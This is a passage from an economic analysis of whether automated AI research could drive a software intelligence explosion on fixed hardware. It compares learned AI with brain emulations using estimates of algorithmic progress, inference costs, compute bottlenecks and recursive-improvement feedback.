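A firm can use extra computers to run more or faster ems, but an AI developer can also use them to train a better AI, as in Davidson's takeoff model. In *GATE*, more computing can likewise increase both the number of digital workers on tasks AI can already do and the share of tasks AI can do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to estimate the gain in ability. They used results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and fitted:

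capability = k log(training computation) + b

Here log is the natural logarithm, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The average estimate of k is 0.168, so ten times as much training computation, with no change in methods, adds about 0.39 to the score, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families of models, so the true gain could be somewhat smaller or larger.

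Developers can also improve answers by spending more each time a model runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test fixed. Spending contributed much less to progress in software engineering and competition mathematics.

The owner of a fixed amount of hardware therefore has a choice that em employers lack:

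number of copies × speed × computation per unit of thought = available computation

The third term is almost constant for ems, but for learned AI it rises when developers use larger models or let them reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If each task needed five times as much computation and capacity grew 4.6-fold, companies could do slightly fewer tasks with their best model than before, though they could run far more copies of an older one.

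### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The best models cost more to run each year, but the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a benchmark from the number of tokens each model used and the lowest price any provider charged. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value.

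Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year. But newer models often write more tokens per answer, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price of finished work. A September 2026 Epoch AI study estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill.

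Even the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range is much faster than the fall in hardware prices that would make ems affordable. In the earlier example, an em that cost 200 times as much as a skilled worker took about 15 years to become competitive. If its cost fell five- to tenfold a year, it would take 2.3 to 3.3 years.

Some of the fall came from cheaper chips and some from competition. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The cost of reaching a fixed score with the best-value open models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware price-performance improved about 1.4-fold a year over the same period, which leaves a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

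The threefold figure applies to models that were good value when they appeared. Across all open models, whether or not they were good value, the cost of achieving a given science score fell only about 1.2-fold a year, no faster than hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many developers were aiming for other qualities, such as speed. The software-engineering data are so sparse that prices there may not have fallen at all.

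Prices also fell faster for more capable models. The price of reaching the highest scores on science questions fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. A human-level system might therefore get cheaper unusually quickly just after it appeared, although the price of answering science questions is a limited guide to the price of doing a whole job.

Ho and colleagues measured a different kind of efficiency, the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given ability. Their central estimate is that this amount falls sixfold a year, but anything from no fall to a 50-fold fall is plausible. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which reflects how much extra computation helps. If it helps less than they think, better algorithms must explain more of the progress.

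Training efficiency gives little direct information about how many copies a company can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the efficiency of running models as the ideal measure. Its combined estimate gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' threefold figure and divides the rest among three other measures.

### Better algorithms that need bigger computers

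Effective compute is convenient because it multiplies hardware by software efficiency, which treats the two as improving independently. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of computation at every scale, though they lacked the data to test this. Another group, led by Hans Gundlach, tested that assumption by training small language models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues began *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) with an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed for training. Together, these improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Other improvements described in the literature accounted for another factor of less than ten, so the total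 gain at small scale was under 100-fold.

Much of the difference came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew as models improved. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2017 gave a ratio of about 77.

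By 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data explained 88 per cent of the efficiency gains the group could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both bring larger efficiency gains at larger scales, so much of what earlier studies counted as better software also depended on bigger computers.

The evidence comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than current ones, so the results for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. They also conflict with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate. That paper had tested whether newer algorithms benefit more from scale and found the effect negligible.

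*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates what is at stake with two equations. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training computation and C the resulting capability:

conventional model: C = A × T

extreme dependence on scale: C = (the smaller of A and T) × T

In the conventional model, doubling A always doubles capability. In the second model, doubling A has no effect if A is already larger than T, because the developer lacks the computation to use the better algorithms. A sudden improvement in software would then raise capability only once the developer had more hardware.

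The same paper offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found algorithms that work best on large computers because they were buying larger computers every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found different improvements suited to that scale. This is hard to test with past data because both computation and algorithms improved throughout the period.

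This problem hardly arises for an em, because engineers who leave out an unnecessary cellular detail can save computation immediately, whether they have one computer or a million.

### Does AI labour cost what its hardware costs?

Under Hanson's wage rule, an em's pay covers its hardware cost, a share of its training cost, and any extra pay needed for competition. Open-weight models come closest to this pricing. Gundlach and colleagues expect providers of these models to charge little more than the cost of the chips, since any rival can offer the same model. Hanson's open-source ems would hold wages down in the same way.

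On the science test in late 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models mostly had the highest scores. Buyers could therefore get good but not leading performance at close to hardware cost. They had to pay more for the best models, and that premium went to the developer, whereas with an em it would go to the worker.

That premium may be shrinking. On the mathematics test, the cost of achieving a given score fell nearly 12-fold a year for the best-value models overall, but less than fivefold for open ones. Gundlach and colleagues interpret such differences as signs of competition, although the uncertainty ranges for the two rates overlap.

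Training is a larger part of the price of AI labour than Hanson's rule suggests. If the developer in the earlier example trains for 100 days and then runs copies on an equally large cluster for a year, training adds about 27 per cent to the hardware cost. If it runs copies on ten such clusters, training adds less than 3 per cent.

This counts only the final training run. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing went to running models and the rest to training and experiments. At that ratio, OpenAI spent about $1.27 on computing for training and experiments for every dollar it spent on running models. An em could use the same training for decades, but AI companies keep replacing their models, so they have less time to recover the cost of each one.

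The rule also assumes that manufacturers can make computers quickly and in large numbers, but they cannot now make enough memory. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. While a shortage lasts, the price of AI labour depends on what companies will pay to rent chips, which can be far above what the chips cost to make.

Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of the chips through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, companies will have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

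### When a person still has to check

An em lawyer can take over a lawyer's whole job, including talking to clients and noticing her own mistakes. Most current AI systems take over individual tasks. In August 2026 Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos reported on a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, in which one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. The survey shows that AI is replacing some human labour, but not that it is replacing whole workers.

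The saving on a single task can be large. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while an engineer might charge $50 to $100. If nobody had to check the work, competition could bring the price of debugging close to the cost of computing.

Checking changes the result. Suppose the engineer earns $75 an hour and the AI does an hour-long task for $5. The engineer spends 15 minutes checking each result, and has to redo one task in five from the beginning:

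| Cost per task | At today's AI price | If AI were free |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $5.00 | $0 |
| Checking | $18.75 | $18.75 |
| Redoing failures | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Total | $38.75 | $33.75 |

AI roughly halves the cost of the task, but halving the price of AI again would save only another 6 per cent, because the total now depends mainly on the engineer's pay. The number of copies hardly matters either. Each task takes an average of 27 minutes of human time, so one engineer can complete about 2.2 tasks an hour whether the firm has ten copies or ten million.

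These figures are invented, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed still needed human intervention. Better models may reduce this share faster than cheaper chips do, because a more reliable agent saves the engineer's time as well as computing.

In Hanson's growth model, wages rise while computers complement human labour and fall once machines can do the whole job. With learned AI, wages could start to fall at different times in different occupations, depending on how much of the work people must still check or finish.

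## Whether automated AI research still waits for hardware

Automating AI research would matter more for takeoff than automating any other occupation, because the work produces better AI. If trained models could do all of it, a company could use a large share of its chips to improve its own software, much as Shulman expected an em project to do. But the em engineers in Shulman's scenario needed hardware mainly to think, and they could test a more efficient em by running it. Testing a new method for making a learned AI system usually means training a model with it, on the same kinds of chips that run the automated researchers.

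Experiments already use most of the hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went to training that did not directly produce a released model. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would advance if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. Without more chips for experiments, many of them might spend their time waiting for results.

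Available computing hardware may still limit automated AI research, a constraint called the compute bottleneck. Whether software can progress faster than hardware depends on how much this bottleneck limits research and how quickly improvements get harder to find.

### How quickly improvements get harder to find

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Applied to AI software, it becomes:

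dA/dt = θ A^φ R^λ

A is software efficiency, R is the research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress. When it is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The returns to software research are then:

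r = λ / (1 − φ)

When λ is 1, this is the exponent k in Shulman's equation. If experiments don't hold back research, AI that does all the research on a fixed stock of chips keeps speeding up its own progress only if r is above 1, as with ems.

How far r is from 1 also matters. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take ten months if r is 1 and about six months if it is 1.2. They take just over two years if r is 0.8, and 85 years if it is 0.5. So with an r of 0.8 there would be no explosion, but software could still improve a thousandfold in about the time that hardware prices take to halve.

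When efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, uses an earlier estimate that efficiency triples each year. The growth rate of effort is an average of the growth rates of staff, experimental computing and AI use, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort also triples each year, which makes r equal to 1.

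Both rates are uncertain. The same paper lists estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and estimates that staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. The formula gives these values of r:

| Yearly efficiency gain | What the estimate covers | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
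| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | First stage of training | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because effort includes computing as well as staff, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Even in that column, r ranges from below 1 to above 1.

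Other reviews are just as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report that Erdil and colleagues found an r above 1 possible, based on imperfect evidence that varied by field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed but says the returns could plausibly be high enough for runaway growth.

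In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore run a simulation many times, varying r, the initial speed-up from automating research, the losses from working in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. That distance matters because r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that a given computer can run.

All estimates of r from past data would be too high for a fixed stock of chips if much of the past gain in efficiency depended on bigger computers, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found.

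### When experiments run short

Research effort is itself a combination of labour, L, and computing for experiments, K. A common formula that gives them equal weight is:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computers, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. When it is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other. When it equals 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

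Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input, so that R is also 1. It then gets ten times as much labour but no more computing. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort becomes:

R = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

More labour makes the last term smaller, but the first ½ stays. Research effort can therefore never exceed 2, even with unlimited labour. Other values of σ give very different results:

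| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

The second row corresponds to a ρ of −0.2, which Davidson discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He puts the ceiling at a roughly 30-fold increase in the pace of software progress, at which a year's progress would take 12 days. A compute bottleneck could therefore still allow a very abrupt change, although a thousandfold increase in labour would bring only a third of the possible gain.

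The ceiling also depends on computing's initial weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing models. If computing has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.5.

Whitfill and Wu combine σ with the returns to research to find when software could improve explosively on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort eventually stops any acceleration unless φ is above 1. A φ above 1 would mean that improvements get easier as software advances, and that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

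### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the choices of AI companies. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, the formula implies that:

computing per employee ∝ (pay ÷ price of computing)^σ

For example, suppose pay doubles relative to the price of computing. A company will use four times as much computing per employee if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

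One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes.

Experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones take more computing each year. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate that replaced the amount of computing with the number of such experiments a company could run, which they approximated by dividing research computing by training computing. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not increase research progress.

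The two models give conflicting answers because they use prices for different inputs. One uses the price of computing, which fell sharply relative to staff pay while companies spent a larger share of their money on it. Buyers do this when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one. The other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the best AI models. Those models grew so quickly that this price rose faster than pay. Companies were then spending a larger share on the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they cannot manage without it.

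The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year implies about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. The error would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the years. Whitfill and Wu call their findings inconclusive in their 2026 paper with Cunningham.

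Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* gives a reason to expect hardware to be less of a bottleneck. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so automated researchers could also reduce the compute their own experiments need. Suppose an improvement lets the same chips run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs double, it hardly matters how well one can replace the other, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1. However, experiments could still become scarce if the compute needed per researcher falls faster than the compute needed per experiment.

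Whitfill and Wu's second model doesn't allow this way around the limit, because it counts experiments at the scale of the largest training run. Better algorithms let a company train a model of a given ability with fewer chips. But if the company still uses all its training chips to make the best model it can, it can't run any more full-scale experiments than before. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how small an experiment can be and still predict results in a large model. Automated researchers could loosen the limit if they predicted those results better than people do.

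Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, from a team at the University of Chicago, suggests that progress will be hard without more hardware. It reports that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most computing to find and check. Other improvements are easier to test. A programmer can quickly tell whether a change makes a model run faster on a chip, but testing a new model design may take a large training run.

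Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly research depends on experiments. Ho and Whitfill think new experiments would help more than further analysis of the existing data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

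### Automating chip research as well

If software research on fixed hardware slowed, automated researchers could also work on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several areas of research whose results help one another.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent better software makes software research produce improvements 0.8 per cent faster and chip research 0.3 per cent faster. Likewise, 1 per cent better chips speed up chip research by 0.8 per cent and software research by 0.3 per cent. To keep its growth rate constant, each area must produce improvements 1 per cent faster for every 1 per cent it advances. Neither can do this alone, because its own progress speeds up its research by only 0.8 per cent. When both advance by 1 per cent, each produces improvements 1.1 per cent faster, so growth accelerates.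 If each area's effect on the other were 0.1 per cent instead of 0.3, the combined speed-up would be only 0.9 per cent, and growth would slow down.

With more areas, or links of unequal strength, the calculation uses a matrix of each area's effect on every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the links' combined strength, is above 1. In the example, it is 1.1.

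The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Simulated growth then becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

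This result is evidence that a shortage of experiments would not stop acceleration for good, but much weaker evidence that software can outpace hardware, because chips also improve in the simulation. Six years is also long enough for hardware prices to halve three times at their usual rate and for companies to build new chip plants. Growth could be explosive in that time and still depend on hardware, as it does in Hanson's version with learning by doing.

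Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* compares three feedback loops and estimates, by judgement rather than measurement, how likely each is to sustain acceleration by itself. It gives probabilities of about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. Chip production, which it rates highest, is the closest of the three to Hanson's em economy and has to wait for factories.

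More chips also need data centres to run in. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led to at least 20 data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Local politics would still decide such disputes even if AI research were fully automated.

### How strong the feedback is now

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. In an unpolished research note on an earlier version of the paper, METR (2026) said it wants to know whether to expect AI progress to accelerate. The September 2026 version is an attempt to measure this.

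It defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would keep speeding up even if human labour and computing stopped growing. The condition has three parts:

r × (response of research to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to software efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on a scale Ho, Denain and colleagues built from benchmark results. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in training compute. On that assumption, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, so one more point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. With r at 1, the feedback sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

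For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The early agent had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, but meeting the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", but that it seems to be getting stronger.

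Nine per cent per point is probably too high, because the staff are thought to have exaggerated their gains. The estimate also treats labour as the only input to research. If labour makes up a third of research costs and σ is 1, workers who are four times as productive raise research effort by only about 59 per cent, or roughly 3 per cent per point. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, smaller than those in Anthropic's survey.

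Other uncertainties make it more likely that the gain exceeds the threshold. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also lower if r is higher, and would be only about 7 per cent with the r of 2.1 from the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth. The difference would be smaller in practice, because a higher estimate of efficiency growth usually goes with a lower estimate of how much extra computing improves ability. Still, a new estimate of r could change the conclusion without any change in the laboratories.

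The paper also describes a way to estimate the response of research from spending. It combines a model's quality with the number of copies, and older data suggest that a one-point gain in quality is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If companies spend efficiently, the response of research equals this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. To exceed the 15 per cent threshold, that share would have to be more than half, even if a point were worth 30 per cent more copies. If a point were worth only 15 per cent more, even spending the whole budget on running AI would not quite be enough. This is only a rough check on the first result, because the quality figures are from 2023 and companies do not publish the share they spend on running AI.

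### Acceleration that stops partway

Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might not stay that way. AI will probably help with some parts of model development more than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause temporary "growth spurts". By Amdahl's law, if AI can reduce only one of two equal training costs, overall efficiency cannot more than double. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If programs already use half of a chip's capacity, better programs can at most double its output.

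People may also still have to do some research tasks for a time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models better technology as both letting the same hardware do more AI research and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Shulman's equation does not distinguish these two kinds of progress, since his ems could do every research task from the start. The paper's model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether hardware would stop the process.

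*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names limits on both data and computing as things that could slow software progress. Automated researchers might be able to create some of the missing data, for example by designing new tasks for reinforcement learning, but data from the physical world would be harder for them to produce.

Acceleration could also stay within a few fields. AI might quickly get better at mathematics, software and improving algorithms, where computers can check the results, but not at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. The economy would then grow much more slowly than the AI companies' research results would suggest.

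### What AI companies report

Most evidence about automation inside the leading companies comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

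Even Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain only half as large as the rise in code, so more code does not mean proportionally more progress. In test results published by Anthropic and OpenAI, their models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but seldom solved complex debugging problems.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rising from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At $600 a day, 250 working days would cost $150,000 per researcher. Willison guessed that the steep rise after July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

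These figures show that OpenAI thinks AI labour is worth paying for, but not how much faster its research has become. If research effort has grown this much without software improving correspondingly faster, the returns to research could be lower than older data suggest. Running agents also leaves less computing for experiments, unless the company buys more chips.

In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts could all be right, since a system that designed its successor alone would still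 need chips to test and train it.
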